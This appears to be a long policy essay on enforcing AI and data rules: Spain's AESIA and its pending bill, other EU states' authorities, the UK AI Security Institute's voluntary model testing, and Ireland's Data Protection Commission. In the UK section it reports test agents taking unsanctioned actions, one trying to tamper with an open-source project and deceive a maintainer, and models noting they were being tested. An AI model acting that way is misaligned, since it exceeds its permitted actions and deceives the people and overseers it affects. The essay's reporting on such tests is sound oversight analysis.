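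The same member asked how many staff had the technical skills to assess a company's system. The director, Alberto Gago, said that the agency employed engineers, philosophers and linguists, but gave no breakdown. That mix is defensible in an agency that has to judge discrimination as well as software, but companies and anyone assessing AESIA would want to know whether it has enough engineers to prove a fault in a product. The agency's location may also make recruitment harder. The government chose A Coruña as part of a policy of moving state bodies out of the capital, so a specialist working in Madrid or Barcelona has to move across the country to take a civil-service salary.

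The governing council voted on 18 December 2025 to replace Belda with Gago, and the appointment took effect on 7 January, according to the official gazette, BOE (2026). Gago had spent eight years at the European Commission and then several in the secretariat of state, where he worked on negotiating the AI Act and setting up AESIA, so he knows the rules unusually well. The secretary of state, who chairs the council and is his former superior, proposed his appointment.

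None of this suggests that industry has captured AESIA. If the agency is biased, it is more likely to favour the government, which buys AI, uses it on citizens and has even built some. At the April hearing Pedreño asked how AESIA made sure that ALIA, the government's own family of language models, respected copyright. When he got no answer he asked again, and Gago's closing reply did not mention it. Gago may have been legally correct not to answer, since copyright in the training of models is a matter for Brussels, but an agency with more distance from the ministry could have explained that.

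### Why an agency can exist before it can fine

A government can create an office, appoint a director and hire staff by decree, but Article 25 of the Spanish constitution requires offences and penalties to have a basis in legislation. A decree on the organisation of an agency does not provide that basis, and the AI Act provides only part of it. The Act's bans bind companies directly, but Article 99 leaves each member state to set the penalties for AI systems and decide who imposes them.

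AESIA's statute gives it the inspection and sanctioning functions that EU law assigns to it. But EU law assigns those functions to whichever authority the member state designates, and Spain planned to designate its authority in the same law that sets the fines. A June 2024 presentation by the prime minister's office already described AESIA as the market surveillance authority (La Moncloa, 2024), but more than a year later AESIA wrote that it "will be designated".

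The press has often missed the distinction. La Voz de Ibiza's *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025* announced that the agency would take on full powers that month, and El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported a year later that it had held them since then, with fines of up to €35 million. The Act's provisions on penalties did begin to apply on 2 August 2025. But the government's bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), gives the power to sanction to the authorities it designates, which would be pointless if AESIA already had that power.

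The mistake may even have done some good, since a small firm that reads El Plural may comply with the Act out of a premature fear of penalties. A large firm with lawyers will know that the fear is premature. It will also know that the Spanish constitution forbids retroactive penalties, so AESIA will never be able to fine a company for a breach that ended before the law took effect.

### The bill

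The cabinet approved a first draft of the bill in March 2025 and sent the final text to Congress on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The bill was an ordinary law when the legal service of Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), reviewed it. It is now an organic law, which the constitution requires for texts that develop fundamental rights. Organic laws need an absolute majority in Congress, 176 of 350 votes, which the governing coalition does not have.

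Congress sent the bill to its economy committee and set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for amendments. At the last reported stage, according to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*, the deadline had passed and the parliamentary process was continuing. The next steps are the committee's report, a vote in the full house and a reading in the Senate.

The text divides supervision by subject:

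| Field | Authority |
|---|---|
| Border management; biometric identification and categorisation | AEPD |
| Justice | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Products that already have a safety regulator, such as machinery or medical devices | The existing regulator |
| Everything else | AESIA |

The AI Act requires especially independent authorities for policing, borders and courts. The bill's explanatory text cites that requirement when it assigns borders and courts to authorities other than AESIA. Its drafters evidently did not think that an agency attached to a ministry would qualify. AESIA would coordinate the other authorities and act as Spain's single point of contact with Brussels. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the means to do its share, AESIA could temporarily take over the work, although it currently has about half the staff it was designed to have.

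Fines would reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and €500,000 or 0.5% for the least serious, according to LexBlog. Companies could reduce their fines by paying early or correcting the fault. The authorities could issue a warning instead of a fine or, at the other extreme, have a system disconnected. These graduated sanctions are well designed on paper. The bill doesn't cover breaches by makers of general-purpose models because the Commission handles those.

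### What AESIA does without cases

Gago told the committee that the agency had published 16 guides to the Act in Spanish and English, answered more than 700 queries from citizens and companies in a year, and joined some 20 working groups of the AI Office. It had also helped to run a sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under supervision. The agency advises other governments as well. Officials from Poland and Lithuania visited in September 2026 to learn how to apply the Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

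AESIA also watches the market. Since February 2025 the Act has banned eight practices, including inferring emotions at work or in schools and building face databases by scraping the internet. Gago said that AESIA had detected none of them in Spain, "which means that in Spain the law is obeyed". Asked how the agency could be so sure, he cited messages from the public, news reports and the staff's own research into systems that organisations announce. These sources are unlikely to reveal an employer who secretly analyses the moods of call-centre workers, and AESIA has no power to compel documents. It also has fewer than 40 staff, so its failure to detect violations is weak evidence that the law is obeyed.

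AESIA has come closest to enforcement in its work on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. It has been running technical tests on the Grok models with Spain's Women's Institute, using material from the national cybersecurity institute, and planned to send the results to the European Commission for its investigations. The tests are useful and a sensible way for an agency without enforcement powers to gain experience, but the Commission will decide any resulting case and get the credit.

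The agency's dealings with companies are friendly. In October 2026 Gago promised to support firms as they adopt AI and said that regulation should become a competitive advantage and not a barrier, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026). This was in line with his brief. The founding plan, AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), lists supervision and sanction first among the agency's functions, but it also calls on AESIA to stimulate the market and avoid over-regulation. Help and persuasion are the base of the enforcement pyramid, but for now AESIA has none of the levels above them. An agency that has only given advice for years may also find it hard to change its habits when it first has to fine a firm it has been helping.

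### The authority that already fines

The AEPD dates from the early 1990s and has a law with penalties, practised procedures and a steady supply of complaints, all of which AESIA lacks. In 2025 it received 30,931 complaints, 64% more than the year before, and imposed over €48 million in fines (apd.cat, *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more*, 2026). About €20 million of the fines were for data leaks. Its president, Lorenzo Cotino, said the agency had done this work with the same staff and budget as in previous years, and he asked for financial independence.

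Complaints determine much of what the AEPD does. In the same year it opened only 14 procedures on its own initiative. Citizens bring an authority evidence it would never find alone, but they complain about what they can see, such as a camera or a leaked password. Few job applicants will ever know that a model marked down their CV.

Even so, the AEPD has acted on AI before the AI agency has. In November 2025 it announced a fine on a person who had circulated AI-generated sexual images with the faces of real minors in Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura. Calero's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* reports that Spanish media called it the first such fine in Europe. The fine was €2,000, cut to €1,200 because the offender admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, and it came more than two years after the AEPD opened its investigation. A fine this small and late is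 a negligible deterrent, but the case established that someone who puts a real child's face into a generated image is processing personal data, and the AEPD can use that reasoning again.

In a much larger case, the AEPD fined the airport operator Aena €10 million for introducing facial recognition for boarding without first completing the impact assessment that privacy law requires. Aena says no data leaked, calls the fine disproportionate and will challenge it in court, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2026). Like the AI Office in its first letters, the AEPD went after a missing document, a violation that is easy to prove.

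In the autumn of 2026 the AEPD turned to issuing warnings. AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) announced a warning to a company that was considering an AI tool to screen and assess CVs. Two weeks later the AEPD (2026) disclosed warnings to two town councils that planned video surveillance with AI functions. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but its rules for such software do not apply until December 2027. Privacy law let the AEPD act before the company had installed the tool.

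Spain still needs an AI agency, because privacy law covers AI only where personal data are involved, and it does little about an unsafe machine or a model that is accurate for some patients and poor for others. But the comparison shows that much of an authority's effectiveness comes from ordinary legal powers that are not specific to AI.

### How other states divided the work

Most governments gave the job to existing bodies. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways and has about 3,000 staff. Its officials already take unsafe radio equipment off the market, which is fairly similar to the work the AI Act requires. The Act also requires independent oversight of AI used in policing, border control and justice, so the government's bill sets up a separate chamber inside the regulator. Germany's data protection authorities objected that,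 under the Act, this work should be theirs.

Italy divided AI supervision between two agencies in a law of September 2025. The Agency for Digital Italy oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, while the National Cybersecurity Agency inspects companies and can penalize them. Both answer to the government, and while the law was being drafted, the European Commission questioned whether such authorities were independent enough to supervise the most sensitive uses of AI. Italy's data protection authority had asked for the role but did not get it. The law also left much of the detail on penalties to later decrees, so Italy, like Spain, named its supervisors before it had fully equipped them.

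Denmark was quicker, passing a short law in May 2025 that named the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the courts' administration as its national authorities. The law took effect on the day of the EU deadline. Finland spread the work across about ten existing regulators from January 2026 and added a board to decide on fines above €100,000, so that no single inspector both builds a large case and judges it.

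The deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025. 高 reports, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, so at most eight can have done it on time. Even that number overstates how prepared governments were, because notifying a contact point takes only a letter and does not mean that the body can investigate anyone. Gago told Congress in April that AESIA was already Spain's contact point, a month before the cabinet sent over the bill that gives it the role.

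A dedicated agency like Spain's has the advantage that its staff work only on AI, whereas staff at a network regulator also have to deal with subjects such as electricity prices. But a new agency has to acquire premises, staff, procedures and a legal basis at the same time, and a delay in any one can hold up the others. Three years after its founding decree, AESIA was still waiting for its legal basis, while Denmark, which created no new agency, was ready on time.

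### The Digital Omnibus

The delays in the member states helped persuade the EU to postpone some of the rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, changed the dates as follows.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
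| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | none | 2 December 2026 |

The package also moved some supervision to Brussels. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a product built on it, as with most leading chatbots, the AI Office now supervises the product as well as the model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive fields, including policing, borders, courts and finance.

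For a company, this means one supervisor instead of up to 27. It also spares small authorities from taking on the richest firms in the industry, though it gives the AI Office more work without a matching increase in engineers. National agencies lose the well-known cases. Grok falls to Brussels both as a chatbot built on its maker's own model and as part of a very large platform, so AESIA's tests of it will only contribute to another authority's case. The agencies keep hiring software, credit scoring, school admissions and machinery, and will have to build their reputations on these cases, which affect a great many people but rarely make headlines.

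Supporters of the delay argue that rules without supervisors or technical standards are worse than late rules. The European standards on how to meet the high-risk requirements were behind schedule, and most states had no working authority. If the rules had applied in August 2026, careful companies would have paid to comply with requirements nobody could explain, and careless ones would have run no risk. An authority that lost a weak case in its first month and became timid would also do lasting harm. AESIA's slow growth supports the argument. It went from about 30 people to almost 40 in nine months, and at that pace it would reach the 80 of its original design in the spring of 2029. Without the 19 recruits and more like them, even the new dates are too early.

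The argument against the delay is that agencies learn by handling cases, and the delay takes away their largest supply. Officials who have never drafted a request for documents, heard a company's defence or seen a judge find fault with a decision will do all of this for the first time in 2028. The postponement also rewarded those who had waited. A company that spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 could have kept it for another sixteen months, and it may now expect another extension. Governments have also learned that the deadline can move, which weakens one of the few pressures on parliaments to act quickly.

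Both arguments have force, but the case for delay rests on the agencies having lacked time, which is only partly true in Spain. The ban on eight practices has applied since February 2025 and the duty to disclose deepfakes since August 2026, so AESIA has had rules to practise on. It has lacked the statute, and a later deadline gives Congress no reason to pass one sooner. The delay does less harm in countries that relied on existing regulators, whose staff, unlike those of a dedicated agency, can go on handling cases under other laws, as the AEPD did with the CV tool.

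The new ban on sexual deepfake systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026, will test this soon. Gago told Congress that Spain had been the ban's main promoter. The AEPD can pursue someone who shares a sexual deepfake, as it did in Almendralejo, but AESIA will not be able to fine the company that sells the software until the bill becomes law.

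## The UK AI Security Institute, which has experts but no power to enforce

Unlike Spain's agency, which has a law on the way but too few engineers, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff. They test the most advanced models, often before release. But Parliament has never given the institute any legal powers, so a company can legally refuse to let it test a model.

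### How it hired so quickly

The British government set up the institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that companies did their own safety research but to no common standard, and that only a government could test for some threats to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. They also argued that governments would regulate AI effectively only once they understood it better, so in effect they chose to build expertise before deciding on rules.

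The institute began with £100 million. The AI Office's funding is €46.5 million, less than half as much, according to Transformer, which used figures from the think tank Center for Future Generations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's managers could offer salaries above the usual civil service scales, though still below what companies pay. They can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, whereas the AI Office may employ only EU citizens. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, told Transformer that its freedom from much of Westminster's bureaucracy lets it act like "great startups within government".

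Uuk told Transformer that many of the institute's staff may work only on advanced models and are not even part of a regulatory system. Uuk found it hard to understand why the AI Office was much less ambitious. One reason may be that the institute's lack of powers helped it recruit. A researcher will probably accept a pay cut more readily to study unreleased models than to draft decisions for judges to review.

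Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, became chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director in 2025, came from government, where he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

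According to an early version of its website, the AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them (36%) technical. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had "over a hundred" technical experts, but gave no total for all staff. The actual number of experts could be much higher, but taken at face value, his figure means the technical team has grown much more slowly since 2025 than it did at the start. The team is still far larger than the AI Office's safety unit, which has about forty people and also has to enforce a law.

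### Testing and publishing

When a company agrees to a test, the institute's staff examine what the model can do in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. They then suggest improvements, which the company can choose whether to make. The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department. Outsiders would have trouble checking that figure because companies usually fix such faults privately.

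The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing and was its first public overview of what the leading models can do, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes now use it. In 2026 the institute released a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

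A 2026 publication about tests that had gone wrong affected both companies and politicians. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) summarises the findings. Between 25 and 28 July the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the tests, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a real open-source project and deceive one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

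Anthropic responded in October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

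The government responded too. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it undertook on 12 October to look at how to identify and report near misses, and to prepare with the institute's help for serious incidents involving agents. The institute cannot take all the credit, because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and Meta's report of a similar case on 6 August also gave ministers reason for alarm. But the findings embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because it had given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Publishing them shows that the institute is at least willing to report bad news.

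### No statute, no right of access, no penalties

Narayan opened his October speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state appointed people to enforce them, at first only four for thousands of mills. The comparison makes the institute look more powerful than it is. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the institute's experts need an invitation, though there are at least 25 times as many of them.

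The institute has no statute, so it depends on ministers for its existence as well as its budget. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and shifted its focus towards crime and national security, without needing a vote. A statement on the UK Parliament's website announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. A later government could also close the institute without a vote.

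The institute's access to models has been uncertain from the beginning. Companies agreed at Bletchley Park to let it test models before release, but by May 2024 reports that some had not done so were worrying a committee of MPs, according to Computer Weekly. Access later improved, and on 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

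This lasted less than two months. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group without giving it to the institute, although similar US organisations had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI both launched further models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A US official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

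The White House dropped the request on or shortly before 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, but that figure starts from Politico's report. The gap was about 40 days from the release of Mythos 5.1.

Once a model is on general sale, the institute can use it as any customer can. This is a poorer test because the safeguards are on, and staff need the developer to lift them to measure the model's full abilities. A warning after release is also less useful, because the company has already told customers what the product does and other people may have found the same weakness.

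A right of access in British law would have been of limited help in September. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, so a duty attached to selling a model in Britain would not have covered it. For the models of 22 September, the companies would have had to either break British law or defy their own government. They might well have broken British law, although a statute would have given them a legitimate reason to argue with Washington.

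Access also matters less if a bad result doesn't require anyone to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. In that case, the company decides. Britain also has no general duty to report AI incidents and no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under the compliance formula, a company that ignores the institute faces an expected penalty of zero and risks only its reputation and the goodwill of ministers.

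### Whether it depends on the companies

Because the institute needs companies' permission to test their models, it has a reason to avoid offending them. A company could respond to a damning assessment by withholding its next model, and staff who foresee this may soften their conclusions without being asked. Staff who have worked at OpenAI or DeepMind may also share those companies' assumptions about which risks are serious, and may hope to return to salaries several times higher.

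People also move from British AI policy into AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". However, Clifford's case concerns a different public body, so it is weak evidence of how the institute's staff behave.

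There is little evidence that the institute has gone soft. Carpenter and Moss would look for a shift towards industry in its findings or policies, but in August it published results that made two of its most important partners look bad. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month later. The White House's request explains this much better than retaliation does, since it covered OpenAI too and fitted a US policy that had already blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. But outsiders cannot rule out other motives, because a company that gives access voluntarily does not have to explain why it stops.

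Several arrangements make it harder for a company to influence the institute's results unnoticed. Its funding comes from the government, not the companies. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is prominent in warning of the technology's dangers, and its managers include people from intelligence agencies and universities as well as industry. Other researchers can inspect its testing software. None of these arrangements helps if a company withholds its model.

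Defenders reply that the institute could not have built its expertise any other way. In 2023 very few people outside a handful of companies had trained or tested a frontier model, so a government that refused to hire from those companies would have had to go without that experience. The companies might also have been less open with officials who could fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

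The argument about hiring is convincing. The MPs who complained about access in 2024 also praised the team as "impressive and growing", Research Professional News reported, and ordinary civil service recruitment probably would not have produced it. The argument about openness is weaker. Larger companies were also reluctant to share information with the AI Office before it could fine anyone, so their reluctance cannot be explained by its penalties alone. The companies also stopped giving the institute what they had shared voluntarily when a more powerful government asked them to stop.

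Britain could keep the testers separate from the enforcers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It also found the AI Security Institute disconnected from regulatory action. The AI Security Institute could continue testing as a scientific body while the new regulator held the powers, which would largely meet the Tony Blair Institute's objection. But companies would know that the testers' findings could reach the regulator, so their dealings with the testers would become less informal.

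### Plans for legal powers

The government that took office in 2024 promised legislation. It agreed in its reply to the science committee that Britain needed a law specific to AI and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but with the modest aim of strengthening its voluntary collaboration with developers.

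Enthusiasm then faded. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. After the summer's incidents, he wrote to the business committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October he went further and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

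The measures he announced that day gave the institute no powers. The government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so that it covers AI systems that escape human control. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

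The business committee's report, published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independently verify companies' safety claims and halt a release. As of early December the government had not introduced a bill to fill these gaps. By convention it replies to a committee's report within two months, so its reply is due in January 2027.

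## Ireland's Data Protection Commission after 2018

Unlike Britain's institute, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), can penalise companies. Since the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, it has been able to fine the largest internet companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. It first fined one of them two and a half years later, when it fined Twitter €450,000. Much larger fines followed, but companies have paid less than 0.5% of the total. The DPC is probably the closest precedent for the authorities that now supervise AI, since it too was a small body that gained large powers over rich foreign companies on a fixed date.

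### The lead-authority rule

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU base is its lead authority and runs the cross-border cases against it. Legislators wanted to spare companies from dealing with a different regulator in every country. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator of a country with about 1% of the EU's population became the lead authority for all five. Between May 2018 and May 2021, the Irish regulator received 21% of the complaints that national authorities passed to one another, according to *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group.

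The lead authority investigates and then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

The other authorities can therefore correct a draft they consider weak, but only after the lead authority writes one. In an emergency they can act without the lead authority, but only on their own territory and for at most three months. This makes it harder for them to overrule a lead authority that delays than one that decides badly.

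### Money and staff

The Irish office was tiny when the technology companies settled in Dublin. It had 27 staff in 2014. In the spring of 2026 it had nearly 300, one of its three commissioners told a privacy conference in Washington, adding that growth "has plateaued" (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*).

The budget was about €4.7 million in 2016, €19.1 million in 2021 and €23 million in 2022, when it was among the five largest in the EU and close to France's €24.3 million, according to *5 years*, another ICCL report (Ryan, 2023). Ryan concludes that a lack of money does not appear to be the main cause of slow enforcement. That is fair for 2022, but in 2016 the office had less than €5 million to prepare for supervising some of the richest companies in the world, and new staff would have needed time to build cases.

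### Undecided cases and overruled decisions

ICCL's best-known finding is that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were still undecided in 2021. Ryan and Toner started from the 164 cross-border cases in which the DPC had confirmed that it was the lead authority. They used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the number of draft decisions each authority had entered in an EU information system. The DPC had sent four in three years, which left 160 cases without one. Spain's AEPD, with a budget of €15.8 million, had sent 41, covering about half of the cases it led.

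The arithmetic is correct, but "major" overstates some of these cases. One person's request to have data erased counts as much as an inquiry into everything Facebook tells its users, and erasure was the most frequent subject of EU-wide decisions in those years. The gap with Spain also narrows if one counts finished investigations. By the end of 2022 the Board's public register held 10 Spanish decisions that followed an investigation and 8 Irish ones, including three that Ryan added from January 2023. Spanish law may keep some decisions off the register, so the Spanish total could be higher. Ireland compares worse with France, which had 54 such decisions on almost the same budget.

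Ryan's 2023 report found that the Board had overruled 75% of Irish decisions in EU-wide cases, but this was six of only eight decisions. Ryan also says the share would be 88% without the three decisions of January 2023. That cannot be right, because five decisions would remain and no whole number out of five makes 88%. "Overruled" here means only that the Board issued a binding ruling, which may change just one part of a draft. Irish cases also had the most at stake, so other authorities had more reason to object to them.

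Even so, the finding is hard to explain away. The Board had done the same to only one decision from any other country, and according to Ryan, a majority of its members wanted tougher action from Ireland.

The DPC measures its work by the complaints it concludes. In its annual report for 2025, it counts 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more than the year before, and four large inquiries (Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*). If a company hands over a user's data after the DPC contacts it, the DPC counts that as an outcome. The same case would probably still be undecided in ICCL's 2021 count, because nobody wrote a draft decision.

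By 2022 the DPC was concluding 83% of cross-border complaints through "amicable resolution", which Irish law leaves to its discretion. This is quick and helps the person who complained, but it leaves the company's practice in place for everybody else. The same eight companies accounted for 87% of the complaints, and Ryan points out that the Board's guidelines advise against settling with repeat offenders or where a practice affects many people.

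The DPC's other defence is legal. Niamh Sweeney, the commissioner who gave the staff figure, said at the same conference that the large investigations are complex and that Irish common-law courts apply "a high level of scrutiny", especially to fair procedures, which makes Ireland slower than civil-law countries. ICCL's comparisons include France and Spain, which are both civil-law countries. A company that never had a chance to answer an accusation may well get the whole decision annulled. But fair procedure can only explain why a draft came late, not why other regulators found it too lenient.

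### The WhatsApp decision step by step

The Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry into WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), on 10 December 2018 after complaints from users and non-users. According to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the commission examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies.

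Two years later, in December 2020, the DPC sent its draft to the other authorities and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million (Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*). WhatsApp had disclosed in a filing the month before that it had set aside €77.5 million, so it seems to have expected a larger fine (BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute*).

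Eight authorities objected. NDTV reported that they disputed the infringements the DPC had identified, whether certain data were personal data, and whether the proposed sanctions were appropriate. The data in question were the scrambled phone numbers of people who did not use WhatsApp. The DPC declined to follow the objections and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021.

The Board ruled on 28 July that the DPC had to amend its findings on transparency, the calculation of the fine and the time WhatsApp would have to comply (European Data Protection Board's *EDPB requests that Irish SA amends WhatsApp decision with clarifications on transparency* (2021)). The fine had to reflect several infringements together, and the Board also thought that Facebook's turnover should count, according to Agence Europe's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines WhatsApp 225 million euros*. The DPC therefore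 had to raise its figure. It adopted the final decision on 20 August and announced it on 2 September. The fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed, and came with a reprimand and an order to bring the processing into line with the law.

WhatsApp appealed against the Irish decision and also challenged the Board's ruling before the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed that challenge in December 2022 because it considered the ruling only an intermediate step. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that dismissal, because the ruling had bound the DPC and left it no discretion (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026)). It sent the case back to the General Court, which must now decide, among other things, whether WhatsApp broke the law.

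The DPC took two years to write its draft decision on WhatsApp, and the dispute with its fellow authorities then took eight months. The courts have had the case for more than five years and have so far decided only where WhatsApp may sue.

### The turn to large fines

In 2022 the DPC imposed more than €1 billion in fines, most of it on Facebook and Instagram. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, and in April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China. The DPC has now imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and Ireland's total is almost four times that of France, which comes second (RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*).

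The DPC imposed the largest fine because the Board instructed it to. Its own draft ordered Meta to stop the transfers but proposed no fine. But no other authority objected to the DPC's draft in the TikTok case. At least seven of the 15 large inquiries that the DPC had completed by spring 2026 went through the Board's dispute procedure.

The DPC has become stricter but not faster. Each inquiry number begins with the year and month the DPC opened the case, so readers can compare it with the decision date to see how long the case took.

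| Subject of the inquiry | Opened | Decided | Years | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (transparency) | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2.7 | €225 million |
| Meta (transfers to the US) | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2.7 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok (transfers to China) | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3.6 | €530 million |
| University of Limerick | July 2019 | December 2025 | 6.4 | €98,000 |
| Google (location data) | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6.6 | €403 million |
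| Tinder (users' data requests) | January 2020 | November 2026 | 6.8 | €11 million |

Consumer groups complained about Google's tracking as early as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The decision on Google covers the company's conduct up to 4 February 2020 and gives it six months to comply (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google had changed several of the practices in the meantime. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the Tinder fine in November, almost seven years after opening its inquiry.

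Sweeney argues that orders to change a product do more good than fines, though fines get more publicity. Instagram and TikTok had to make the accounts of users under 18 private by default and report to the DPC until it was satisfied. Ryan agrees that compliance orders are the strongest tool in the GDPR, though he found only 49 across the EU in four and a half years.

Companies can challenge orders too. In June 2026, the DPC was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

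### Fines imposed and fines paid

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists every fine with its status on 20 April 2026. Added up by the year of the decision, the list gives these totals:

| Year of decision | Imposed (€ million) | Collected (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2021 | 225.3 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 1,077.6 | 17.6 |
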